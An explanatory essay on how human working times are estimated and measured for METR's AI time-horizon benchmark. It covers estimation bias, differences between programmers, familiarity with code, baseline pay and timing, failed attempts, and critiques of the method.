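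One explanation is that people estimate a project by adding up the steps they can think of, which leaves out the steps and problems they didn't think of. Someone taking an outside view asks how long such projects usually take, and that figure already includes the surprises. The experiment fits this explanation. Software developers, who broke the work down in the most detail, gave the lowest estimates, averaging 665 hours. Engagement managers, who handle contracts and clients, averaged 1,487. In the three industrial projects, estimates for individual activities showed little bias towards optimism, as one would expect if the missing hours belong to activities that nobody listed.

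Another explanation is that people remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, an outside view based on memory will also be too optimistic, and only written records can help. Jørgensen reports in the 2014 overview of estimation research that documented data from past projects and checklists of easily forgotten activities both improve accuracy. Records would help under either explanation, but the improvement from checklists favours the idea that people forget steps.

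A third explanation is that people have motives to give low estimates, which can win a contract, please a manager or make a developer look capable. This would explain why underestimation is common in bidding but not in in-house work, a difference that is hard to explain by errors in thinking alone. Motives and forgotten steps probably both matter, but forgotten steps are the greater concern for METR because a week-long task has many more places for unexpected debugging than a ten-minute one.

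### Experience, feedback and group estimates

Years of professional experience do surprisingly little to improve people's estimates. *Better Sure than Safe?* describes a study of software maintainers in which a simple model, based only on whether a task was large or small, predicted major unexpected problems better than the maintainers did. In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen recommends choosing estimators who have a relevant background and a good record of estimates, rather than simply the most experienced people.

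Relevant experience probably helps because people often seem to estimate by feel. In *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen analysed recordings of seven teams estimating two projects each. In about 80% of the discussions that led to a number, nobody explained where it came from. Typically, one person proposed a figure based on a feeling and the others accepted or adjusted it. If such feelings come from memories of similar jobs, a senior developer who has never done a similar job has little to draw on. Jørgensen also describes a bidding study in which 35 companies priced the same project. The highest bid was almost 30 times the lowest, and the companies with the least relevant experience typically bid lowest. Bids also reflect business strategy, so this evidence is only suggestive.

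Practice would help more if people found out how wrong their estimates had been. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at over 100 projects in six organisations for their study of ranges, but only three had both ranges for individual activities and actual hours recorded in a comparable form. Hannay concludes from earlier research, in *Better Software Effort Estimation*, that feedback on accuracy does not by itself cure optimism, overconfidence or inconsistency. A developer who learns that a job took twice as long as expected still doesn't know whether the estimate was bad or the overrun was bad luck.

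Groups estimate more accurately than individuals. When the 20 professionals discussed the 2,400-hour project in teams of four, the average estimate rose from 1,088 to 1,548 hours, still well below the actual effort. Two of the five teams gave ranges that contained the actual effort, compared with two of the 20 individuals. The teams' ranges were no wider, so the improvement came from better central estimates.

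According to the 2014 overview, the average of several independent estimates is also likely to be more accurate than most of the individual ones. If four people each have a typical error of a factor of two and their errors are unrelated, the geometric mean of their estimates has a typical error of about 1.4. But independent estimates are hard to get. Four people who have all heard that a task is "about a day's work" share an anchor, and averaging won't remove its effect.

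### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on a given task. They reported how long they worked and usually recorded their screens.

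For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average results come to the following.

| Judgment or measurement | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Recorded working time | 119 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |

The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Instead, AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

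Yet their forecasts for individual tasks were useful. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, but they were wrong about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. Judging the tools' effect is different from judging a task's length, because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

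The slowdown result is now out of date. It applies to tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to experts working on code they knew very well. METR (2026) published results in February from a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the real speed-up was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

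METR calls these data very weak evidence about the size of the gain, but its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed up developers. Developers also now seem able to tell where the tools help. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

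Later claims are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the amount of code merged at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there. Others at METR disagree with the modeling. The 2025 trial does not show that these figures are wrong, but it is a good reason not to treat self-reported speed-ups as measurements.

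### Judging how long someone else would need

Benchmark designers have to judge how long a task would take a stranger, but most of the experiments had people estimate how long it would take them personally. Grimstad and Jørgensen, for instance, asked consultants to estimate the effort "it would require for you" to do each task.

There is little direct evidence on how well people judge the length of other people's work, and it is mixed. *Better Sure than Safe?* cites one field study in which people estimated their own work more accurately than that of others. In the 2,400-hour experiment, however, the engagement managers gave more accurate estimates than the developers, although the managers would have written none of the code. Knowing how to do the work can supply relevant detail, but it can also encourage people to add up steps and forget some.

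METR's trial offers another comparison because the economists and machine-learning experts were judging other people's work. Their predictions were further off than the developers', but they were predicting the average effect of AI tools, not the length of any task. None of these studies asked people to estimate how long a fixed benchmark task would take an unknown professional and then timed several such professionals. Benchmarks with both estimated and measured times, such as the SWE-bench Verified repairs, come closest to a direct test.

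Some of the experimental findings should also apply when people estimate how long someone else will take. Inconsistency and anchoring don't depend on whose work is being judged, since they also appear in judgments unrelated to software. The wish to look fast should matter less here. But a designer who already knows the solution may underestimate how long a newcomer would spend looking for it.

If METR's estimators first hear that a task is meant to take 40 hours, their estimates may agree closely but all be wrong. Collecting estimates separately, in random order, and before anyone mentions a target length would make their agreement more informative.

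## How working time varies with skill and familiarity

Timing people avoids guessing how long a task takes, but the time still depends on who does it. One person can take much longer than another if they are a less skilled programmer or don't know the code. These differences matter for METR because it has only a few successful baselines for most tasks.

### The 28-to-1 ratio

The most famous figure for differences between programmers, 28 to 1, comes from an experiment designed to compare two ways of debugging. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether programmers debug faster at a live terminal than when they hand in their program and wait two hours for the output. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote one program to evaluate algebraic equations and another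 to find the path through a maze. They debugged one at the terminal and the other with the two-hour wait. On the algebra program, the slowest programmer needed 170 hours of debugging and the fastest needed six.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, points out that this ratio mixes differences between people with differences in their working conditions. It pools both debugging methods, and the hours for the slower method included time spent waiting. Among people working under the same conditions, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had written their programs in assembly language, which spells out individual machine instructions, and two of those three people were the slowest. Without those three, the ratio drops to 9.5 to 1.

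The ratio of the slowest person's time to the fastest person's is a poor measure of how much people vary, because it grows with the size of the group. Suppose that a programmer a quarter of the way from the slow end takes twice as long as one a quarter of the way from the fast end. If the logarithms of programmers' times follow a bell curve, the slowest of 12 will typically take about five times as long as the fastest. Among 1,000 programmers with the same spread of ability, the ratio will be about 28.

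Prechelt collected 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks and found differences close to a factor of two. He split each group into a slower and a faster half and compared their medians. The slower half usually took less than twice as long, except on programming tasks, where the gap was larger. The slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Prechelt also cites a 1984 field study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations, in which the slower half took 1.9 times as long as the faster half.

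Most of Prechelt's participants were computer science students with similar training, so he suspects that working programmers differ more. Few of the experiments made everyone continue until the solution was fully correct, so a weak programmer could finish on time by handing in worse work, which also hides some of the variation. Times can vary more when people write a whole program. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses later data from Prechelt, in which people writing the same program in Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17 to 1. The middle half took between 7.25 and 18.5 hours, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1.

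Even a factor of two matters when a human time estimate is based on only one or two people. If the middle half of a population spans that factor, a randomly chosen person has about an even chance of being more than 1.4 times faster or slower than the median. Most of this error is random and averages out when different people do different tasks, but a benchmark that recruits mainly fast people will have times that are all too short for the average professional. That bias would probably be constant across task lengths, because Prechelt found no sign that people differ more on longer tasks and, if anything, they seemed to differ less.

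### Four companies build one system

The same job can take different amounts of work for reasons other than skill. *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) describes how the Simula laboratory asked 81 companies to bid for a web-based system to track its studies. Thirty-five sent bids, and the prices varied about three times as much as bids for Norwegian road projects of similar cost. Simula then paid four of the companies to separately build the whole system from the same 11-page specification. Each team had two developers and a project manager, and the researchers checked their CVs to make sure they had similar training and about three years' experience.

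The most expensive company charged 6.4 times as much as the cheapest. The cheapest also needed the most help from Simula, 155 hours compared with 85 to 108 for the others. When Anda and colleagues added the cost of those hours at €60 each, the ratio fell to 3.4.

Prices are an unreliable guide to effort. One company's project manager considered cancelling halfway through to avoid losing more money, so its price didn't cover its work. Calendar time varied much less than price. The most expensive company finished first, in 65 days, with developers who worked on the project full time. The cheapest took 79 days, and the other two took more than 81.

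The four systems did the same things but differed in quality. The cheapest was unreliable, and experts who read its code expected it to be hard to maintain. Anda, Benestad and Hove, who also analysed the four projects, describe working methods that ranged from quick "code-and-fix" programming to careful analysis and design. They estimated the effort with a standard formula and got 413 hours, which was close to the actual effort of the company with the lightest process, which built its version with little attention to code quality.

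How long a task takes a person depends on how good the work has to be. Benchmarks set a pass mark, and the person being timed can stop as soon as their solution meets it. A professional who also has to leave clean code for colleagues would often need longer.

### METR's contractors and maintainers

Familiarity with the code can change working time by far more than a factor of two. Kwa and colleagues tested this on five real issues, or requests to fix or improve something, from one of METR's internal code repositories. METR's staff had recently dealt with all five. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so the researchers split it, making six tasks. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to finish each task, and asked outside contractors from among METR's baseliners to do the same work.

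Maintainers then scored the solutions by hand, as if reviewing a colleague's proposed change. A solution got 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if they had only minor quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework.

Only four of the six tasks have times for both a maintainer and a contractor.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
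|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Add missing weights to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

METR's often-repeated statement that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers is based on only these four comparisons. The ratios are also less precise than they look, because every maintainer time is a multiple of five minutes, which suggests rounding. If the first fix took three minutes, the contractor took 27 times as long, and if it took seven, 12 times as long. The lowest ratio comes from a contractor whose solution wasn't ready to use. METR normally leaves unsuccessful attempts out of its human times, and without this one the range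 is 14 to 19.

The test also reflects differences in general expertise, not just familiarity. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description doesn't contain and most outside experts don't have. A maintainer might remember a similar bug, know which file to open, or know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair. But some contractors lacked more general knowledge. Some asked what bootstrapping (a common statistical technique) was, and others didn't know DVC, a publicly available tool for managing data. A programmer who knew statistics well but had never seen METR's code might have been much faster than these contractors.

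The gap was smaller when people only had to judge a solution. Contractors took eight minutes on average to score one, and maintainers took three and a half. But the maintainers' scores were much more consistent, with correlations of 88 to 91% between different maintainers, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors.

### Which human time matched AI performance

Kwa and colleagues gave the same tasks to three AI models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and the newer version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the contractors' times fitted the models' success better than the maintainers' times did.

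A rough calculation supports them. The three models had time horizons of about 9, 39 and 29 minutes on METR's main suite. The time horizon formula converts these into expected success rates for tasks of any length, assuming that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon (the middle of the range in METR's paper). The table compares the expected rates with the models' average scores on the four tasks.

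| Model | Expected from maintainer times | Expected from contractor times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

For all three models, the contractors' times give a much better prediction. An average score isn't quite the same as a success rate, but that can't explain differences this large.

However, the averages combine very different results on individual tasks. The models earned nearly all their points on the missing-file error and the half of the split issue. They failed completely on the statistical procedure and almost completely on the comments. Writing comments in ten files was the simplest task for the maintainers, who finished it in under five minutes, yet none of the models completed it in about 30 attempts. A five-minute task should have been easy for o1, with its 39-minute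 horizon. The contractor took 93 minutes to write the comments, which makes the failures less surprising, but a contractor took almost as long to fix the missing-file error, and o1 usually fixed it.

The models and the contractors also struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. The models' success rates may have matched the contractors' times partly by luck, and the match could disappear as models get better at handling large codebases. The leading systems now have time horizons of around a working week, so these failures are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

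### Opposing effects of skill and context

Kwa and colleagues expect two differences between METR's baseliners and ordinary employees to affect measured times in opposite directions. The baseliners lack context, which makes the times longer, but they are probably also much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the times shorter.

Suppose, for illustration, that knowing the code halves the time a job takes, and that high skill halves it too.

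| | New to the code | Knows the code |
|---|---|---|
| Average engineer | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Highly skilled engineer | 2 hours | 1 hour |

METR would measure two hours, the time taken by a highly skilled engineer who is new to the code. An average employee who knows the code would also take two hours, because the effects of skill and familiarity cancel out. A highly skilled employee who knows the code would finish in one hour, half the measured time. In reality, nobody knows the size of either effect on METR's tasks, and it would be a coincidence if they were equal.

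METR designed the main suite's tasks to need very little context, whereas the issues in the internal test came from everyday work. Knowing the organisation would help an employee less on a self-contained puzzle than on a bug in a program they helped write. The 5- to 18-fold gap therefore doesn't show how much context affects completion times on the main suite.

The gap between contractors and experienced insiders matters more when interpreting a time horizon in an ordinary workplace. New junior engineers often take weeks to become useful to a company. If an AI system performs like a contractor on their first day, its two-hour horizon may correspond to jobs that an experienced colleague finishes in a few minutes. A factor of 5 to 18 is two to four doublings of the time horizon, which would noticeably push back the dates in any forecast based on insiders' working time.

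### Familiarity on longer tasks

That factor does not apply to tasks of every length. Steve Newman, a software developer who analyzed METR's paper, first used it to adjust a forecast for month-long tasks. In the discussion that followed, he agreed with a critic that the advantage of familiarity should shrink as tasks get longer, because newcomers learn while they work. Someone new to a project might need two months for a job that takes an insider one month, or perhaps six months in an especially difficult field. They would be unlikely to need 18, because they would no longer be a newcomer after the first few months.

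METR's four comparisons fit this argument fairly well. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers, which looks more like a fixed addition of about 80 minutes than a constant multiple. If the contractor had needed 16 times as long as the maintainer on the statistical task, it would have taken more than five hours. The contractor stopped after less than two, but the solution still needed work, so the time needed to finish it is unknown. Only one of the four tasks took a maintainer more than five minutes, which is too little evidence to tell whether the difference is fixed or proportional.

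If newcomers always needed 80 minutes more than insiders, the apparent pace of AI progress would depend on whose time was used to measure it. A five-minute job for an insider would take a newcomer 85 minutes, and a four-hour job would take five hours and 20 minutes. If an AI system's horizon rose from the shorter job to the longer one, it would grow almost fourfold in newcomers' time (just under two doublings) but 48-fold in insiders' time (more than five doublings). Newcomers' times would therefore make progress look too slow to anyone interested in insiders' time, because insiders' proportional advantage shrinks as jobs get longer.

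Newman counters that tasks may have to be quite long before this learning makes a difference. Few people would study a whole codebase to fix one small bug. As AI systems advanced from one-minute tasks to hour-long ones, the people METR compared them with may have remained newcomers, with much the same handicap at every task length. In that case the bias would have been roughly constant over this range and would only start to shrink on longer tasks. Longer tasks also tend to involve more of the codebase, so there is more to learn.

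Newman is probably right that insiders' advantage over newcomers eventually shrinks as tasks get longer, since otherwise a newcomer would need years for a project that takes an insider two months. The task length at which it starts to shrink is much less certain. Finding out would require timing both groups on the same tasks, from a few minutes to several weeks long.

### Choosing the reference person

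Five minutes and 81 minutes are both correct times for fixing METR's missing-file error, and which one to use depends on the question. A company choosing between a freelancer and an AI system should use 81 minutes. A maintainer who gives the job to an AI system saves at most five minutes and still has to check the result. METR's maintainers spent an average of three and a half minutes checking a result, though less on easy issues. The same AI fix can therefore save the company more than an hour of a freelancer's time but save the maintainer only a minute or two.

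Datasets differ in whose working time they report. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long a task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. METR's contractors didn't have that familiarity, so some of the gap between their times and the annotators' estimates may come from this difference rather than from poor estimation. Even within TH1, METR's own staff timed the steps of under a minute, while outside contractors timed the longer tasks. If the staff were faster or slower than the contractors would have been, the times are biased in a way that depends on task length, even though they were all recorded accurately.

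How long a task takes a person depends on how skilled they are and how well they know the code. METR's choice to use a skilled professional who doesn't already know the code is sensible for a benchmark, because it can hire many such people, while most codebases have only a handful of maintainers. But a "two-hour task" on METR's chart may take much less time for someone who works with the code every day.

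## Timed human attempts at benchmark tasks

METR paid skilled professionals who were new to the code to attempt its tasks, and timed them. TH1, the task suite from March 2025, uses more than 800 of these timed attempts, or baselines, which total 2,529 hours of work. Kwa and colleagues describe how METR collected the baselines, which matters because pay, timing rules and the treatment of failures can all lengthen or shorten the measured times.

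### Recruitment, pay and timing

Most of the TH1 tasks that take longer than a minute come from HCAST. METR hired outside contractors with backgrounds in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them. The contractors had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes METR's methods, METR recruited the contractors mainly through its employees' professional contacts. TH1 uses only part of HCAST. Across the full collection, 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each.

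The contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems and generally got the same instructions and tools. METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. It recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it discarded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. To succeed, a contractor had to reach the same target score that AI systems need to pass.

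METR paid baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. According to Witkin, the success bonus was half the hourly rate multiplied by baseliners' average time on the task, and the fastest person could also earn the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. Suppose two contractors on $80 an hour both succeed, one in an hour and the other in three. The average is two hours, so each gets an $80 success bonus, and the faster one gets another $160 for speed. Both earn $320 in total, but the faster one has two extra hours for other work.

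For RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour research problems, METR used the same pool of people and similar incentives, but gave contractors eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. These contractors could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than an unaided person would reach, which would make AI systems look weaker than they are.

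The 66 shortest tasks form a set called SWAA, for "software atomic actions". In one, the participant picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR's usual recording setup adds a few seconds to tens of seconds, too much for a task that takes two seconds, so METR employees did these tasks in a purpose-built web app. The clock started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. Three or four people attempted each task. METR had written 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one person failed.

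Of the 249 SWAA baselines in TH1, 236 were successful. For HCAST, METR kept 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts. The rest were failures, attempts with problems, or attempts at tasks outside TH1. METR had to estimate the human times of 21 HCAST tasks, so the 286 successes cover the other 76 or so, an average of just under four per task. Easy tasks probably have more, and some hard ones may have only one or two.

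### Averaging a few people's times

With so few people per task, the choice of average makes a noticeable difference. Suppose three people finish a task in 30, 48 and 150 minutes. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 76 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 48 × 150, which is 60 minutes. METR uses the geometric mean, so it would call this a one-hour task. The arithmetic mean is 27% higher, close to the 25% gap that METR reports for its real tasks.

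METR has two good reasons for using the geometric mean. Completion times tend to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long, and the geometric mean suits such data. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts AI systems' success better than the arithmetic mean does. But an employer who wants to know what a job will cost needs the arithmetic mean, because slow workers' extra time costs money too.

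The 25% difference also gives a rough idea of how much baseliners vary. With about four people per task, a difference of that size would arise if individuals typically took either a little over twice or a little under half the average time for the task. That fits the spread of about 2.3 that ErnestScribbler used in the LessWrong reanalysis.

A spread of 2.3 makes the human time for any single task quite uncertain. The geometric mean of four successful baselines will typically be off by a factor of about 1.5, and a single baseline by a factor of 2.3. A single baseline may therefore be no more precise than an expert's estimate, for which a typical error of about a factor of two seemed reasonable, so most of the advantage of timing people comes from timing several of them.

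### What happens to failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of its human time estimates, which makes the estimates too short. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish after three, five and seven hours, and the other two are still working when their time runs out at eight hours. The geometric mean of the three successful times is 4.7 hours, but the median for all five people is seven hours, however long the last two would have needed.

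Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for using incomplete observations like these. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, because they know those patients survived at least until then. Similarly, a failed eight-hour attempt would count as evidence that the person needed more than eight hours. METR says analysing its failures this way would increase the measured lengths of its tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises AI systems' horizons by 28 to 47%.

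The bias is probably largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. If nearly everyone finishes a ten-minute task, leaving out failures hardly changes its human time. On a ten-hour task, the people who succeed may be the quickest third, and their average is a poor guide to how long the others would have taken. Kwa and colleagues are therefore less confident in the times for long tasks and expect them to be too short. If they are, AI systems may be improving faster than METR's chart shows.

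METR still had reasons to leave failures out. Many contractors seemed to fail because they lacked the right expertise, were interrupted or got bored, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task would be for an AI system. The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to make a quick guess or give up early if they expected to earn more on another task. If someone abandons a six-hour task after 20 minutes, researchers using survival analysis can infer only that the person needed more than 20 minutes.

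Basic survival analysis also assumes that people who stop early would have taken about as long as those still working at that point. That probably isn't true here, because people often give up when they are stuck and would probably have taken longer than the others. Even a corrected human time could therefore be too short. But treating someone who lacks the necessary knowledge as merely slow would make the task look longer than it is for a qualified person.

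Filan (2026), in *47*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, raises a more basic objection to using only successful attempts. Most adults can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes, and someone who knows calculus may take about as long to solve a simple differential equation. The two tasks are about equally long if only successful attempts are timed, even though far fewer people can solve the equation.

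David Rein, the METR researcher who managed the development of HCAST, replied that METR wants to separate length from expertise. By 2025, AI systems could solve mathematical olympiad problems that very few people can, yet they still had trouble with mundane tasks with several steps. A scale based on how few people can do a task would not have shown that weakness. Rein thinks time may come closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, though he admits that this is hard to define. His answer is a convincing defence of measuring length, but it means two tasks with the same human time can differ greatly in how many professionals can do them.

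### Where baseliners spent their time

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task with a human time of ten minutes may therefore involve between two and a half and seven and a half minutes of actual work.

The same overhead hardly matters on long tasks, so it affects the trend in the same way as a newcomer's fixed handicap. An eight-hour task is 48 times as long as a ten-minute one. If five minutes of each is overhead, the remaining work is 95 times as long, so METR's times would undercount the progress of an AI system that advanced from the shorter task to the longer one by one doubling.

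How much of this time to subtract is debatable. A professional also has to read a request before acting on it, so some of the reading time should count, but time spent learning METR's submission system should not. SWAA's timing excludes the general instructions, so the shortest tasks are timed differently from the HCAST tasks.

In the recordings, baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. Witkin takes this as strong evidence that METR's times are inflated. The times are probably too long for a specialist who does such things every week, but for other programmers, looking things up is an ordinary part of the work, and a freelancer would bill for it.

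### The baseliners' own time horizon

METR can calculate a time horizon for people as it does for AI systems, by fitting a curve to their successes and failures. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of about eight hours. About half of people should finish within that limit if the task takes a typical person eight hours. The measured horizon was about an hour and a half, shorter than the 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

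Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because it counts people who guessed, got bored or moved on to a better-paid task as unable to do the work. They also reviewed the attempts and report that people sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. The comparison with o3 therefore doesn't show that AI had overtaken skilled programmers by April 2025.

METR's explanation is plausible, but it also reveals a weakness in its measured times, which come only from successful attempts. If many capable people gave up, those who persisted may not be typical of skilled professionals. If the pay scheme caused the failures, METR can't assume that it had no effect on the successful attempts.

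### Comparing AI systems with people at each length

The usual time horizon requires a 50% success rate at every task length, but people don't meet that standard on long tasks. The curve fitted to METR's baseliners implies that they would succeed at only about 22% of 16-hour tasks. An alternative is the human-relative horizon, the task length up to which an AI system succeeds more often than people do. It is the length at which the AI system's fitted success curve crosses the curve for people.

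In the time horizon formula, people have a 50% horizon h of about 98 minutes and a slope β of 0.39. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58. These values give the following success rates.

| Human time of the task | METR's baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5 does better on short tasks, but its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The length t at which the curves cross is

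log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

where h₁ and β₁ belong to the AI system and h₂ and β₂ to people. For GPT-5, t is about four and a half hours, or roughly twice its usual time horizon.

The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so the result is extremely unstable when the curves are nearly parallel. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a slope of 0.40, almost the same as the baseliners'. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That number has no practical meaning beyond the fact that the model's fitted curve stayed above the human curve at every task length METR had tested.

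Better-motivated baseliners could reverse that result. If people succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the human-relative horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would drop to 36 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, the same change would cut the horizon from 440 minutes to 39. The 50% rate is a guess, but a reasonable one for people with a strong incentive to keep going.

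Human-relative horizons also grew much faster, doubling every 1.9 months up to late 2025, compared with every seven months for METR's usual horizons over the same period. In an extrapolation from those data, AI systems overtake METR's baseliners at all task lengths around mid-2026. Using stronger human results moved that date to late 2026 or 2027, but changed the horizons themselves much more.

METR designed its baselines to time successful work, so they are a poor measure of how often people succeed. Comparing AI with what people achieve is still sensible, especially for someone who wants to know when AI can replace people. Today's leading AI systems, with horizons of about a working week, would almost certainly beat the same baseliners at every task length in TH1, but that result would mean little unless METR first paid people in a way that made them persist.

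### Witkin's criticism of the sample and the pay

Nathan Witkin argues that these baselines are too poor to support any conclusion about how fast AI is improving. He objects to the small number of people per task and to METR's recruiting through its own professional network. The people METR timed are not a random sample of programmers or of people in general, although its chart describes task lengths "for humans".

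METR did not comment on the article before publication, but its researchers have addressed similar criticisms elsewhere. Rein told Filan that METR would learn little about real work by timing randomly chosen people, because most of them would never do these tasks. METR instead wants to time people who might plausibly do such work as their job. It also accepts that top engineers, such as those at leading AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, but considers consistent conventions more important than which people it times.

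A random sample of software engineers would be useful here, though Rein is right that a random sample of humanity would not. METR's contractors are not a random sample of engineers and are probably more skilled than average. Consistency is also hard to guarantee when different people attempt different tasks.

Witkin also thinks that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly. Only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so someone who didn't expect to win it could earn more by taking longer. In the example of the two contractors on $80 an hour, the slower one earned as much as the faster one. But whether working slowly earns a contractor more depends on what else they could do with the time. An hour on a new task would bring in the same $80 as an extra hour on the old one, plus a chance of new bonuses.

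Hourly pay may have lengthened some baselines, but there is better evidence that the pay scheme produced too many failures. METR saw its contractors respond to the scheme by giving up or guessing so they could move on, which suggests that they had other work available. Obvious time-wasting would also have been risky because the attempts were recorded. Paying a fixed fee for each success would remove the reward for slowness, but it might make people even quicker to abandon hard tasks.

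Witkin also objects to the confidence intervals on METR's chart, which METR calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the AI systems' attempts while treating each human time as exact. He is right that this leaves out the uncertainty in the human times. But he goes too far in saying that, because the same people did several tasks, nobody could calculate proper intervals. Statisticians often deal with repeated measurements of the same person, for instance by resampling people instead of individual attempts. Such methods can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, which is a separate problem.

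Witkin expects the missing uncertainty in human times to be enormous, and for a single task it is. With four baselines and a spread of 2.3, a 95% confidence interval would run from less than half the stated time to more than double it. But errors on different tasks partly cancel, and ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the confidence intervals of AI systems' horizons by only 14%. The main danger is a bias that affects many tasks in the same direction.

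Witkin suggests one such bias. METR's baseliners sometimes worked on tasks outside their speciality, and specialists might finish the long tasks much faster while saving little time on the short ones. In that case, METR's long tasks are shorter than they seem, and AI has improved more slowly than the chart shows. One long task, for example, asks for two different inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. Rein says that this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions, because a person has to know which published attacks to adapt.

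Leaving out failures has the opposite effect and makes long tasks look too short. Nobody has timed enough specialists on METR's long tasks to tell which bias is larger. In the comments on the Transformer article, a reader argued that the chart must still contain some information. Witkin replied that people should not change their views because of it, except to accept that AI is getting better at software engineering, which nobody doubts.

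That conclusion is much too strong. The time horizon grew by a factor of 3,300 between GPT-2 and o3. The errors could explain most of that rise only if they were hundreds of times larger on long tasks than on short ones, and none of the problems Witkin describes would produce a difference nearly that large. His objections are stronger against precise claims about the last year or two, when horizons grew by a much smaller factor.

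### What timing people can prove

A successful baseline proves that somebody could complete the task in the recorded time using only the instructions and tools provided. An estimate can't prove this because the expert making it may misunderstand what the task requires, overlook a fault in the scoring program, or forget how much a newcomer has to learn. METR had people complete every task at least once to make sure it was possible. Many of these test runs involved METR's own staff or looser conditions, so METR left them out of its measured times, though it used some in making its estimates.

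Timing several people also shows how much they differ, and recordings show what they spent their time on. METR learned from its recordings that instructions took up much of the time on short tasks. Other researchers can reanalyse the data with a different average or with failed attempts included. They can't do this with an estimate of "six hours" unless the estimator also explains where the number came from.

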